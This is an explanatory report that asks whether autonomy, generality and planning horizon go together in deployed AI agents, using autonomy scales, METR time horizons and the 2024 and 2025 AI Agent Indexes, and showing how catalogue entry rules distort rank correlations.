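# Do autonomy, generality and planning horizon go together in deployed AI agents? What the catalogues show

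## What do autonomy, generality and planning horizon mean, and why ask whether they go together?

An AI agent is a computer program that uses an AI model to choose actions and carry them out. The model, usually a large language model, only takes in text or images and produces text. Software around it turns some of that text into actions, such as running code the model has written, opening web pages, editing files or sending messages, then passes the results back so that the model can pick the next action. Developers use the word "tools" for the connections between the model and these actions. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) similarly defines an agent as compound software that contains one or more AI models and acts within an environment. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system equipped with tools that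 let it take actions.

Companies sell agents for programming, customer service, legal analysis and much else. These agents differ in autonomy, generality and planning horizon. Autonomy is how far the developers have designed an agent to work without its user's involvement. Generality, or task scope, is the range of tasks and domains it can handle. Planning horizon is how long a course of action it plans and carries out, which can be measured in steps, in running time or in the time a skilled person would need.

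Writers on AI often treat autonomy, generality and planning horizon as a package. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) attributes both the promise and the danger of agents to their ability to do more complex tasks with less oversight. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) combines all three properties, describing agents as systems that pursue complex goals in several domains under limited external control. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) quotes a framework, released by Singapore in January 2026, which says there is no consensus on a definition but lists independent planning and action over multiple steps as common features. A definition can combine properties that real products don't, so finding out whether these three go together requires looking at the products.

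### Autonomy as the role left to the user

Roboticists generally understand autonomy as the ability to operate for a long time without a human operator. Feng and colleagues define it by the user's role, regardless of how long the agent runs. Their scale has five levels, L1 to L5, each named for that role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The user is the person or AI agent that makes the initial request.

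An imaginary example is meant to show that the levels describe design, so only the level changes. The agent keeps the same model, the same tools (it can browse the web, operate a screen, run code and write documents) and the same request, which is to help the user understand how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

At L1 the user breaks that request into parts and directs the work. The agent suggests queries when the user opens a search engine, summarises a report if asked, and offers code completions when the user starts analysing a dataset. At L3 the agent drafts the plan itself and shows it to the user, who might tell it to leave the statistics until the research questions are settled. It then works through the plan, asking along the way which strands of the literature deserve more attention. The user can pause it and comment but may be unable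 to take over the work. At L5 the agent reads the literature, forms its own questions, downloads government data, writes the analysis code and polishes the report. The user can only watch an activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

An L2 agent and its user plan together and divide the work, and the user can take over any part at any time. An L4 agent contacts the user only when something blocks it, such as a missing password or an action that needs sign-off.

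A level on this scale therefore describes one configuration of a product, and the same product can have more than one level. By default, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, requires the user to approve each action, but Anthropic reports that users can also let it approve its own actions for a whole session.

### Separate grades for autonomy, goals and generality

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade several properties side by side and call the result an agentic profile. They adapted their autonomy scale from the one engineers use for self-driving cars. In the table, the "principal" is the person or group the agent acts for.

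| Grade | Autonomy (A) | Goal complexity (GC) | Generality (G) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as the principal dictates | Has no goal, so is not an agent | Performs no task in any domain |
| 1 | Automates one task; the principal directly oversees the rest | Pursues one goal fairly directly | Masters one task, such as a single game, with no transfer |
| 2 | Automates a range of tasks; the principal stays ready to take over | Pursues one goal through a more complex sequence of actions | Masters a family of closely related tasks, such as board games |
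| 3 | Does most tasks alone but needs input on critical decisions | Splits a complex goal into subgoals and pursues them fairly directly | Works across domains that call on different cognitive abilities |
| 4 | Does all tasks alone in certain circumstances, with oversight outside them | Balances and sequences many subgoals, some of them hard in themselves | Works across most domains of human cognitive work |
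| 5 | Does all tasks with no oversight or control | Generates its own goals without bound and interprets vague ones | Does every human cognitive task |

A fourth scale, efficacy, covers how much an agent can change its surroundings and how much those surroundings matter. The paper grades four systems on these scales, including the Go program AlphaGo and a Waymo self-driving car, and no two have the same profile.

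The two autonomy scales measure different things. Feng and colleagues grade what the developers have set the agent up to do. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define autonomy as a capacity to act without external direction, and most of their grades describe what a system can do alone. A highly capable agent that must consult its user before every action is plainly low on the Feng scale, but a grader could argue for a 3 or a 4 on the Kasirzadeh and Gabriel scale. The choice of scale matters for any comparison with generality, because a better underlying model tends to raise capacities of every kind at once but does not change the developers' design decisions.

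Goal complexity is also broader than planning horizon, though several catalogues of agents use it in place of planning horizon. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel explain it with a maze. A goal grows more complex with the number of steps to the exit, the choices at each junction, the actions that must happen in parallel and the overall size of the maze. Reading a thermometer every minute for a year is therefore long but simple, while choosing an interest rate for a national economy, one of their own examples of a complex goal, can come down to a single decision. They do suggest plan length as a rough proxy for goal complexity, measured by the time people need for the same tasks.

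### How long is a planning horizon?

That yardstick comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) defines it as the length of tasks, measured by how long they take human professionals, that a model can complete autonomously with 50% probability.

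To estimate it, METR assembled software and research tasks that take people between one second and 16 hours. Skilled people attempt them under roughly the same instructions as the AI, and as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful human times. (Some tasks have no reliable human times, and there METR relies on estimates.) The researchers then run the model on every task and fit a curve to its successes and failures. One way to write the curve is

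p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for a task, p(t) the model's chance of success, and β a number that sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h the chance is one half, so h is the horizon. For Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model at the end of 2025, the estimate was about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

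The figure stands for the human labour that a model can replace half the time. Models usually do the work much faster than people, so the figure is not the time for which a model can work alone. METR (2026) puts that natural misreading first in a list of limitations.

Running time is a different measure. Anthropic used Claude Code data to measure how long the agent worked in each turn before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted around 45 seconds, while the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes at the January 2026 peak. Anthropic calls this an imperfect proxy for autonomy, since a more capable model finishes the same job sooner, as does an agent that splits the work among several helpers running at once.

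One can also count the steps an agent takes before a person intervenes. The number of steps affects reliability because the chances of error compound. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) points out that each step of a 20-step job must be about 97% reliable for the job to come out right half the time (0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54). But steps are hard to define, since opening a file counts as one and running a simulation overnight may too.

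Different measures of planning horizon can rank the same two agents in opposite order. Suppose one agent checks a server every minute for 30 days and alerts nobody because nothing goes wrong. It makes 43,200 checks without intervention, though each would take a technician only a few seconds. Another agent takes 20 minutes to produce a market analysis that would take a skilled analyst a full day, and its developers make it stop for approval after every action. The market-analysis agent has a much longer horizon if horizon is measured by how long a person would need for the task, but the server monitor has a much longer one by running time or by steps without intervention. The step count is low for the market-analysis agent partly because it has to stop for approval, so using that count to measure horizon partly measures autonomy a second time.

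An agent's horizon varies with the kind of work, which makes general agents harder to grade. METR reports that horizons for mathematics are fairly similar to those for software, while those for visual computer use, such as clicking through a graphical interface, are 40 to 100 times shorter. It estimated Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. One number may be enough for a narrow agent, but someone grading a general agent has to choose between its best domain, its typical domain and some kind of average.

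### Why the combination matters

If the three properties can vary independently, developers and regulators can limit one and keep most of the value of the others. A company could offer an agent that handles any office task but never acts without approval, or one that runs a warehouse unattended but can do nothing else. If the properties only occur together, limiting one means losing the others, and competitors who refuse the limit gain a large advantage.

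Aguirre bases a policy on this point. He argues that the most acute risks come where high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence meet, a combination that he considered unique to humans in March 2025. He describes AI systems at that time as capable but narrow, general but dependent on constant oversight, or autonomous but limited in scope. He would make developers strictly liable for systems that have all three properties, so that they answer for harm even without fault, and would give a safe harbour to systems that lack one. A self-driving car, which is autonomous but narrow, would stay under its existing regulation with no enhanced liability. The essay's chapter *Engineering the future* adds examples that have only one of the properties: a bot that bids in auctions (autonomous), a small language model (general), and AlphaGo (capable). Aguirre calls the systems that he wants companies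 to build instead "Tool AI".

Planning horizon has no axis of its own in this scheme. Aguirre lists planning among the abilities that autonomy requires, so if evidence showed that autonomy and horizon vary separately, he would have to say which of them creates the risk. The scheme is also in some tension with a note in the same essay, which says that the capabilities current systems lack, including planning and memory, are not independent and that an increase in one typically accompanies increases in others. His policy can still work, because a developer can require approval before a very capable model acts, whatever else the model could do. Generality is harder to remove than autonomy. A customer-service product may refuse every question unrelated to refunds, but the underlying model is still general, and the next configuration may make its other abilities available.

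### Two expectations

Feng and colleagues expect no fixed link between an agent's autonomy and its agency, which they define as the capacity to carry out intentional actions. In their view, a developer with a given model, tools and environment can still choose how much to involve the user. Their example is an agent whose only tool is a calculator. Its autonomy is high because it runs continuously in the background of an application, processing large volumes of sums with nobody watching, but its agency is low because it has so few tools. An agent that has many tools and deliberately asks for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. Agency in this sense is related to generality, since an agent with one tool can attempt few kinds of task.

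The example proves that the combination can exist, but not that it is common. Feng and colleagues concede that capability and environment clearly influence autonomy. They also propose a test that would set an agent's autonomy level by the least user involvement it needs to pass a set of tasks, so more capable agents would tend to earn higher levels. Some of their remarks point to a negative relation, however. They note that a less capable agent can act autonomously on simple, well-scoped tasks, while L1 suits high-stakes expert work. Developers who followed that advice would give narrow agents more autonomy than ambitious ones.

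In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen expects strong pressure in the other direction. He argues against the idea that AI could stay safe by giving answers and leaving action to people. The standard example of such an AI is Google Maps, which works out and displays the best route but leaves the decision to the driver.

Gwern argues on economic grounds that the person becomes the bottleneck. If a human overseer accounts for half the time each decision takes in high-frequency trading, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double the overall speed. The better the AI becomes, the more is lost by keeping the overseer. Customers also want the result and have little use for advice alone. Gwern also argues that agents should end up at least as intelligent as tools, and probably more so. An agent can do whatever a tool does, simply by refraining from action, and the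 skill of choosing actions also helps it choose which data to learn from, how long to compute and when to look something up. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly argues that training AIs to be effective makes them behave more like agents, and that the laboratories want this because it makes business sense.

Gwern concedes that regulation, fear of rare disasters and worry about many systems failing together may slow the change. He also lists a dissenter, Eric Drexler, who argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that narrow tools would still win economically.

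Gwern's argument is less clear about generality than it first looks. His economic examples (trading algorithms, military drones, airliner autopilots and chess programs) are all narrow systems. The bottleneck argument applies to narrow systems as well as to broad ones, perhaps better, since their results are easier to check. If competition pushes every kind of system towards autonomy, autonomy will rise without tracking generality. The link with horizon is tighter, because having a person approve each step costs more when there are more steps. If Gwern is right, autonomy should go together more reliably with horizon than with generality.

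### What a rank correlation can show

Grades such as A.3 or L4 have an order but no units, so the appropriate summary is a rank correlation, which uses only the order. Kendall's version works by comparing pairs of systems. If the system with more autonomy also has more generality, the pair agrees; if it has less, the pair disagrees. With no ties, the coefficient is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of disagreeing pairs, divided by the total. Suppose five agents have autonomy grades 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and generality grades, in the same order, 2, 3, 1, 5 and 4. Of the ten pairs, seven agree and three disagree, which gives (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4. The value +1 means that the two orders match exactly, and −1 that one is the reverse of the other. Near 0, knowing which of two agents is more autonomous hardly helps in guessing which is more general. (Six-point scales produce many ties, and other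 versions of the formula adjust for them.)

The coefficient treats the gap between grades 1 and 2 as equal to the gap between grades 4 and 5. It also doesn't show why two grades rise together. A better model might have raised both, or buyers might want both. Nor does it measure how many systems are high on all three properties, which Aguirre's argument depends on. Agents whose grades never exceed 2 can have perfectly correlated grades, yet none of them would worry him. If half of all agents were high on each property and the three properties were wholly independent, every correlation would be zero, but one agent in eight would still be high on all three.

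## What do the AI Agent Indexes show about the three properties?

Calculating a rank correlation requires a list of agents graded on each property. The closest thing to such a list is the AI Agent Index, a public catalogue that researchers from MIT and other universities have compiled twice, for the end of 2024 and the end of 2025. The 2024 Index grades none of the three properties, and the 2025 Index grades only autonomy, which it reports by type of product. The 2025 Index calculates no correlation among the three, so any conclusion about whether they go together has to come from its descriptions of what the products are for and what they can do.

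### The 2024 Index

*The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) documents 67 systems as they stood on 31 December 2024. Each system has an "agent card" with 33 fields, including the developer's country, the underlying model, the system's tools, its intended uses and any safety tests. No field records how large a part the user plays. A reader could try to infer autonomy from the notes on how a system plans, which actions it can take directly and how people can shut it down, but a list of available actions doesn't show whether the agent needs permission to take them.

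Planning appears mainly as an entry requirement. Every system had to show some long-term planning to be listed, so the requirement can't be used to rank the listed systems by planning.

The 2024 Index offers a little more on scope. Casper and colleagues sorted its 67 systems into six domains: software, computer use, universal, research, robotics and other. Fifty of them (about 75%) specialise in software engineering or computer use. These 50 can't all be counted as narrow, because "computer use" means open-ended work with computer interfaces and includes some of the broadest systems on the list. An agent that can operate any program on a screen might both book a flight and fill in a spreadsheet. The domains also can't be fully ranked by generality. "Universal" is clearly broader than "other", which holds niche products such as LinkedIn's recruiting agents, but a research agent isn't inherently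 more or less general than a programming agent.

### Thirty agents and an autonomy level

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cuts the list to 30 prominent agents to cover each in more depth, with 45 fields per agent. It relies on public information and developers' corrections, not experiments. One field, absent from the 2024 cards, places each agent on the L1 to L5 scale. Kevin Feng, who helped design the scale, is also an author of the Index, so the grades at least come from a team that knows the scale well.

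The 2024 and 2025 editions of the AI Agent Index don't form a time series. Only nine fields stayed the same, according to the index's *Further Details* page, and the kind of system covered also changed. In 2024, 18 of the 67 systems came from academic projects, while the 2025 list consists of products that people can use without software engineering skills. Staufer and colleagues published the 2025 paper at the FAccT conference in Montreal in June 2026, but its data describe the products as of 31 December 2025. The index's website still carried that edition in August 2026.

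The 2025 Index sorts its agents by how people mainly use them:

- Twelve are chat applications with tools, such as Claude Code and ChatGPT Agent.
- Five are browser-based agents, which mainly operate web pages or the screen of a computer or phone. One is Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent from the search company Perplexity.
- Thirteen are enterprise platforms, such as Microsoft Copilot Studio, on which companies set up agents to automate office work.

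### Autonomy by type of product

Chat assistants generally have L1 to L3 autonomy. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT carry out one set of actions and then wait for the next prompt. Their low grade comes partly from the interface, which returns control to the user after every turn regardless of what the model could do alone.

Several chat products reach higher autonomy levels. Staufer and colleagues grade regular chat at L1, but they grade "deep research" modes, in which the model searches many sources and writes a report, at L3 to L5. They put Claude Code at L1 to L4 and ChatGPT Agent at L2 to L4. According to the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry, the user can take over the work and hand it back (L2), and the agent can ask for feedback (L3) and sometimes continue if none comes (L4). It still needs the user for certain steps, such as buying the items in a shopping cart.

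Browser agents are at autonomy levels L4 to L5. Users can't easily steer Comet from the time they send a request until it finishes. The AI Agent Index's *Comet* entry leaves open whether the product is L4 or L5, because the annotator never saw it ask for approval. The paper reports the same difficulty steering Browser Use, an agent that automates repetitive work on websites, and counts two of the five browser agents and five of all 30 agents as having this limitation. ChatGPT Atlas and Opera Neon, also browser agents, give users a little more control through a "watch mode" for overseeing critical actions live, and four of the 30 agents stop for high-risk steps such as logging in or paying.

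The membership of the group of five is also not fully settled. The paper's text treats Browser Use as a browser agent, but the AI Agent Index website classifies it as an enterprise agent and lists the five browser agents as Alibaba's Mobile-Agent, ByteDance's UI-TARS-desktop, Atlas, Neon and Comet. In a group this small, reclassifying one product changes a fifth of the evidence.

Enterprise platforms are graded separately for designing an agent and for running it. While a business user designs the agent, usually by arranging triggers, actions and limits on a visual canvas, the platform's AI helps at L1 to L2. Once deployed, the agent often runs at L3 to L5. A new email or a database change starts it, and it may do the whole job with nobody involved. Staufer and colleagues name six platforms whose agents often work this way, including Glean, n8n and Copilot Studio. The list is incomplete,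 because their case study of a seventh, HubSpot's Breeze, puts its agents at L5 when automatic triggers start them. The AI Agent Index's *Agentforce* entry grades Salesforce's deployed agents lower, at L3 to L4, because they can ask the user for feedback and approval.

The design grade, L1 to L2, describes a person building an agent with some help from AI, while the deployment grade, L3 to L5, describes the agent doing the job it was built for. Only the deployment grade is relevant to whether autonomous agents are also general. Averaging the two would make enterprise agents look moderately autonomous, when many of them are among the most autonomous in the catalogue.

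The website also describes 13 of the 30 agents, across types, as having "frontier levels of autonomy", but doesn't define the level required. It lists four of the 13 as disclosing safety evaluations of the agent itself. Three of those four (ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex) are on the chat list, so at least three of the 13 belong to the type with the lowest typical autonomy.

### What the 2025 Index holds on scope and horizon

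The two fields that come closest to measuring generality are the uses a developer advertises for its agent and the actions the agent can take. Developers advertise 12 of the 30 agents, spread over chat and enterprise products, for research and gathering information. They advertise 11, mostly enterprise products, for automating workflows in business functions such as sales, support and human resources. They advertise seven, mostly browser agents, for operating websites and other interfaces, for example to fill in forms or make bookings.

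The actions differ more sharply. All five browser agents click, type and navigate. Eight of the 13 enterprise platforms use connectors to update records in customer databases, and Staufer and colleagues find that enterprise agents tend to have more constrained sets of actions. Four command-line agents edit files and run terminal commands, which in practice lets them do anything a programmer could do by writing code. Twenty of the 30 products, including 12 of the 13 enterprise platforms, can also gain tools later because they support the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. By this measure, enterprise agents are the easiest type to extend, even though their actions are the most constrained.

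Enterprise platforms pose a further difficulty because their advertised uses describe the platform, while their autonomy grade describes an agent built on it. Salesforce advertises Agentforce for eight uses, including customer service, coaching, product recommendation and appointment scheduling. A company might use it to build an agent that only schedules appointments, and the L3 to L4 grade would apply to that agent. Pairing the grade with all eight uses would describe a combination of autonomy and generality that perhaps no deployed agent has.

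There is even less evidence on planning horizon. The Index has a field called "autonomy level and planning depth", but its guidance requires only a level from L1 to L5. No field covers the number of steps an agent takes, how long it runs or how long its tasks would take a person. Agents had to be able to make at least three tool calls on their own to be included, which is a very low threshold for long-term planning. Nine agents have published scores on capability tests, but these tests cover coding and computer use, so the scores can't be used to rank all 30 agents.

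The table below, compiled for this report, puts these findings side by side. The autonomy levels come from Staufer and colleagues, but they did not choose the evidence for scope and horizon.

| Type | Autonomy | Advertised uses | Actions | Evidence on horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat (12 agents) | L1–L3, with some modes and products reaching L4 or L5 | Research, open-ended requests, coding | From text and images only to files, terminal and browser | One set of actions per prompt in regular chat; more independent work in deep research |
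| Browser (5 agents) | L4–L5 | Forms, orders, bookings and other online errands | Clicking, typing and navigating, on some products across a whole computer or phone | A whole request carried out after one prompt |
| Enterprise (13 agents) | L1–L2 in design, L3–L5 once deployed | Workflows in sales, support, IT and human resources; some research | Mostly connectors to business software and changes to records | Starts whenever a set event occurs; no figure for the length of each run |

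The last column can't support a ranking. An enterprise agent that waits for emails may run for months, but each email might need only two or three actions. Like the server monitor in the earlier example, it would have a long horizon by running time and a short one by the human labour in each task. A browser agent planning a holiday would probably have a short horizon by running time and a long one by human labour.

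### Are broader products less autonomous?

At first glance, the broader products in the table seem to have less autonomy. Developers can test an agent that does one known job and then let it run, but they have reason to keep users involved when those users might ask for anything. Chat assistants fit this pattern, since they are broad and mostly at L1 to L3. Deployed enterprise agents also fit it, since they do narrower jobs at L3 to L5.

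Browser agents don't fit the proposed pattern, in which narrow scope goes with high autonomy. Perplexity advertises Comet for "everything that can be delegated", from sorting out an inbox to ordering groceries and managing finances, and Staufer and colleagues describe its autonomy as the highest in the AI Agent Index. Classifying browser agents as narrow because they act only in a browser would not save the pattern, since some chat assistants have an even narrower range of actions. The Index lists ChatGPT's action space as text and images returned to the user, so by that measure ChatGPT has narrow scope and low autonomy.

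The choice matters a great deal when there are only three types to compare. Going by typical grades, browser agents have the most autonomy, deployed enterprise agents come next and chat assistants have the least. Suppose that chat assistants are broader than enterprise agents, and only the place of browser agents is in doubt. Kendall's coefficient then takes one of three values:

- If browser agents are the narrowest type, all three pairs disagree and the coefficient is −1.
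- If they fall between enterprise and chat, one pair agrees and two disagree, which gives −1/3.
- If they are the broadest, two pairs agree and one disagrees, which gives +1/3.

So one debatable judgement about five products can turn a perfect negative correlation into a positive one. Even the −1 would be weak evidence, because three items have only six possible orders and a perfect reversal would occur by chance one time in six.

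### Why types can't stand in for individual agents

Including more types of agent would reduce the role of chance, but a relation between group averages still need not hold among the members of each group. Assuming that it does is called the ecological fallacy. For example, three chat agents might have generality grades of 3, 4 and 5 and autonomy grades of 1, 2 and 3 respectively, while three enterprise agents have generality grades of 1, 2 and 3 and autonomy grades of 3, 4 and 5. Within each type, the more general agent is always more autonomous, a correlation of +1. The averages show the reverse, since chat agents average 4 for generality and 2 for autonomy while enterprise agents average 2 and 4. If we ignore type and compare all six agents, the more general agent is more autonomous in six pairs and less autonomous in seven, and two pairs tie on one of the properties, so the correlation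 is close to zero.

In the 2025 Index, Staufer and colleagues defined the types of agent by interface and customer, so the groups also differ in ways unrelated to generality. Chat products take turns with the user and enterprise agents respond to events, and either fact could explain the autonomy grades even if generality had no effect.

The entries for individual products are more informative. Here are six of them, with the types as given on the website.

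| Product | Type | Autonomy | Advertised for | Acts through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser Use | Enterprise | L5 | Extracting data from websites, filling in forms | Browser |
| Comet | Browser | L4–L5 | Anything the user can delegate | Browser |
| HubSpot Breeze | Enterprise | L1–L3 in design, up to L5 deployed | Business workflows built from templates | Internal databases and company tools |
| ChatGPT Agent | Chat | L2–L4 | Complex tasks "from start to finish" | Browser, and a terminal with limited network access |
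| Claude Code | Chat | L1–L4 | Coding | Files, terminal, MCP |
| Agentforce | Enterprise | L1 in design, L3–L4 deployed | Eight business uses | Reading and writing company data, replying to users |

At their highest levels, Browser Use, Comet and Breeze reach L5, though Comet's grade is uncertain, and the other three products reach L4. Comet and ChatGPT Agent have the broadest advertised uses, but Comet reaches L5 and ChatGPT Agent only L4. These six products show no sign that broader products are more or less autonomous, but they aren't a random sample. Comet, Breeze and ChatGPT Agent are the paper's case studies, chosen partly for public interest, and Claude Code is the paper's sample entry, chosen because its documentation was so complete.

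Comparing pairs of products is more useful than counting them. Comet and ChatGPT Agent do similar tasks, and both can act in a browser. But OpenAI makes its agent stop for approval at checkout, while Staufer and colleagues report that Comet, once started, runs without stopping for approval. The two products differ far more in autonomy than in scope, and this difference seems to be the developers' choice.

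Browser Use and Comet, by contrast, both act through a browser and are both at or near the top of the autonomy scale, but their advertised uses are far apart. The AI Agent Index's *Browser Use* entry quotes the company's offer to extract data and fill in forms for people who want to automate repetitive work. An agent that can fill in any form on any website could presumably order groceries too. Much of the gap may therefore be due to marketing, with one company selling to businesses and the other also to households. Any measure of generality based on advertised uses will partly reflect who the customers are.

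Staufer and colleagues have published the full annotations for all 30 agents, so a researcher could add a generality grade to each and calculate the missing correlation. The main obstacle would be the brevity of the filled-in fields, which average 14 words. Missing data would be a smaller problem, since only 227 of the 1,350 fields lack any information, most often those on safety and on how agents interact with other systems. Staufer and colleagues included Claude Code because it can do general-purpose work through code, but its whole entry under advertised use is "coding agent". A grader could therefore call it narrow based on that field or broad based on its actions.

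Even if every grade were accurate, a correlation among so few agents could arise by chance. With 30 agents and no ties, chance alone would produce a Kendall coefficient beyond about ±0.25 less than one time in 20. Among the five browser agents, only a perfect match or a perfect reversal of the rankings would be that unlikely, and many of their grades would tie anyway because the Index puts browser agents at L4 to L5.

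### Changing the mode of a single product

Comparisons within one product avoid some of these problems, because the developer, the customers and often the underlying model stay the same. The AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* entry says that in plan mode the product is most like a simple chatbot, while with automatic approval on it can take multiple steps, using different tools, without asking. Together, these modes cover most of the range from L1 to L4. When a user switches from approving each command to automatic approval, Claude Code becomes more autonomous, but its range of possible tasks doesn't change because it still works through the same files, terminal and connections.

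This supports Feng and colleagues' view that developers can set an agent's autonomy separately from its capabilities. Their example was an imaginary calculator agent, while this one is a widely used product. The same switch lengthens the agent's planning horizon if we measure it in steps without intervention, but changes it little if we measure it in human working time.

Deep research differs from regular chat on all three properties. The user gives up control for longer, and autonomy rises from L1 to somewhere between L3 and L5. The agent works through a longer chain of searches, and its range of tasks narrows to producing one kind of product, a researched report. This is roughly what one would expect from Gwern's argument about the disadvantages of keeping a person involved. However, autonomy and horizon rise together partly because of how the autonomy scale is defined. The Index's guidance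 describes L3 as the level at which the agent "takes initiative over extended time horizons", so an annotator who sees a long run has a reason to give a higher autonomy grade.

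## How do the rules for entering a catalogue change the correlation?

If a researcher added a generality grade to each of the 30 agents in the 2025 Index and correlated those grades with autonomy, the result would describe only agents that had already passed tests of autonomy, planning and generality. Such tests can weaken a correlation that exists among deployed agents in general, and some can even produce a negative correlation between unrelated properties.

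### What an agent needed to enter the 2025 Index

Staufer and colleagues required an agent to meet all four "agency" criteria, at least one of three "impact" criteria and all three "practicality" criteria.

| Group | Criterion | What the agent needed |
|---|---|---|
| Agency (all four) | Autonomy | Level L2 or higher |
| | Goal complexity | At least three tool calls on its own, starting from a high-level task |
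| | Environmental interaction | Write access to a computer and a choice of tools |
| | Generality | Versatility across related tasks |
| Impact (any one) | Public interest | 10,000 searches, or 20,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub if open source |
| | Market significance | A developer worth at least $1 billion |
| | Developer significance | A developer that had signed certain safety commitments or belonged to certain industry lists |
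| Practicality (all three) | Public availability | A product open to the public |
| | Deployability | Usable with little set-up and no software engineering |
| | General purpose | Able to do general-purpose tasks in practice |

The autonomy requirement is unclear. Staufer and colleagues describe it as operating with minimal human oversight, yet they set the minimum at L2, where the agent and the user share the work. They also quote Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's definition of grade 3, a system that needs input only on critical decisions, and treat it as equivalent to L2, though it sounds closer to L3 or L4. In practice, they seem to have applied the looser reading and judged each product by its most autonomous mode, since ChatGPT is on the list even though its regular chat is only L1.

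Two of the entry criteria set a minimum for generality. The agency criterion requires versatility across related tasks, which is roughly grade 2 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale. The general-purpose criterion is much stricter because it excludes agents specific to one domain, such as coding or legal analysis. To pass it, an agent needs roughly grade 3, which means it can work across several domains. Staufer and colleagues applied this test to what an agent can do rather than how it is advertised, so they admitted Claude Code and excluded GitHub Copilot.

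These rules were designed for a study of who develops the most influential agents, where companies deploy them, how developers evaluate them and which safeguards the agents have. The agency criteria come from existing definitions and cover the elements that bear on economic and scientific impact. The general-purpose rule was added to keep the agents with the broadest impact. These are sensible choices for studying what prominent developers disclose, and they cause problems only when someone uses the list for a purpose it wasn't designed for, such as measuring a correlation.

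### From 95 candidates to 30 agents

Staufer and colleagues found their candidates by asking ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in research modes. They report 95 candidates, although the list in their appendix has 96 lines. They screened these against the criteria, kept the ambiguous cases until they had annotated them fully, and ended up with 30 agents. They also consulted two experts on Chinese AI and compared their candidates with three other lists, including the 2024 Index.

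The paper names the candidates but doesn't say why each one was rejected. Some reasons are easy to guess by comparing the candidates with the names on the AI Agent Index website. At least 15 of the rejected candidates are programming tools, including Cursor, Devin and Replit Agent. Harvey, a tool for lawyers, and Sierra, a tool for customer service, are also missing. OpenAI's Agent SDK is a kit for software developers, so it would have failed the deployability test however general it was.

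Some of the rejected systems are highly autonomous. Feng and colleagues put the programming agents Devin and SWE-agent at L4 and The AI Scientist, which automates research, at L5. Including narrow agents with this much autonomy would lower the correlation between autonomy and generality. Leaving them out could therefore make the two properties look more closely linked than they are, whereas restricting a sample usually makes a correlation look weaker.

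### The 2024 rules

Casper and colleagues chose systems with a decision graph based on four characteristics of agency. An agent should accomplish goals without precise instructions, affect the world with little human mediation, act as if pursuing an objective, and make and carry out long-term plans. According to the AI Agent Index page on the 2024 edition, the aim was to capture systems that could have significant impacts.

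Casper and colleagues left out systems that could not do a diverse range of tasks in an open-ended way, such as MentatBot, which only proposes solutions to requests in a code repository. This rule sets a minimum level of generality, though a lower one than in 2025, since even LinkedIn's recruiting agents met it.

They also left out systems without meaningfully more agency than ChatGPT-4o, which could already search the web, hold an open-ended conversation and follow a customised prompt. They excluded Taskade, Talkdesk and IBM's WatsonX for this reason. The comparison covers all four characteristics together, so a system might pass with modest planning but very direct effects on the world, or the reverse.

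In the final step of the graph, Casper and colleagues could admit other systems at their discretion. They did so only for announced but unreleased systems from leading companies, such as Google's Project Mariner. They also suggested that future catalogues could narrow their scope by requiring a high level of agency or expected impact. The 2025 Index narrowed its scope in roughly this way, which leaves less variation for studying a correlation.

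### Three kinds of rule

We can illustrate the effect of such rules with a very large hypothetical population of agents in which autonomy and generality each follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). A catalogue could admit only agents that score above average on both properties, on their total, or on at least one of them.

The calculations below use Pearson's correlation coefficient because the standard formulas for selection are written for it. Unlike Kendall's, which uses only the order of the scores, Pearson's measures how closely the points fit a straight line, so the size of the gaps between scores also matters.

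| Rule for entry | Share of agents admitted if the properties are independent | Correlation among admitted agents if the true value is 0 | Correlation among admitted agents if the true value is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above average on each property | 25% | 0 | 0.36 |
| Above-average total | 50% | −0.47 | 0.18 |
| Above average on at least one property | 75% | −0.30 | 0.25 |

If autonomy and generality are independent across all agents, their correlation stays at zero in a catalogue that sets a separate minimum for each. Among agents that are at least average on both, knowing an agent's generality still doesn't help predict its autonomy.

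If the true correlation is 0.6, the correlation among catalogued agents is smaller. On a scatter plot, all the agents form a long, tilted ellipse, and the entry rule keeps only its upper right part. This shortens the ellipse much more than it narrows it, so the remaining points look less like a line.

The exact figure comes from the averages within that corner. Write r for the true correlation and measure both properties in standard deviations from their averages. The share of agents above average on both is

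P = 1/4 + arcsin(r)/(2π)

which is 0.352 when r = 0.6. Among these agents, each property has a mean of (1 + r)/(2P√(2π)) = 0.906. The mean of its square is 1 + r√(1 − r²)/(2πP) = 1.217, and the mean of the product of the two properties is r + √(1 − r²)/(2πP) = 0.961. Subtracting 0.906² from each of the last two gives a variance of 0.397 and a covariance of 0.141. The correlation is the covariance divided by the variance, or 0.36. *Moments Calculation For the Doubly Truncated Multivariate Normal Density* (2012) covers the general case, with any number of properties and any cut-offs.

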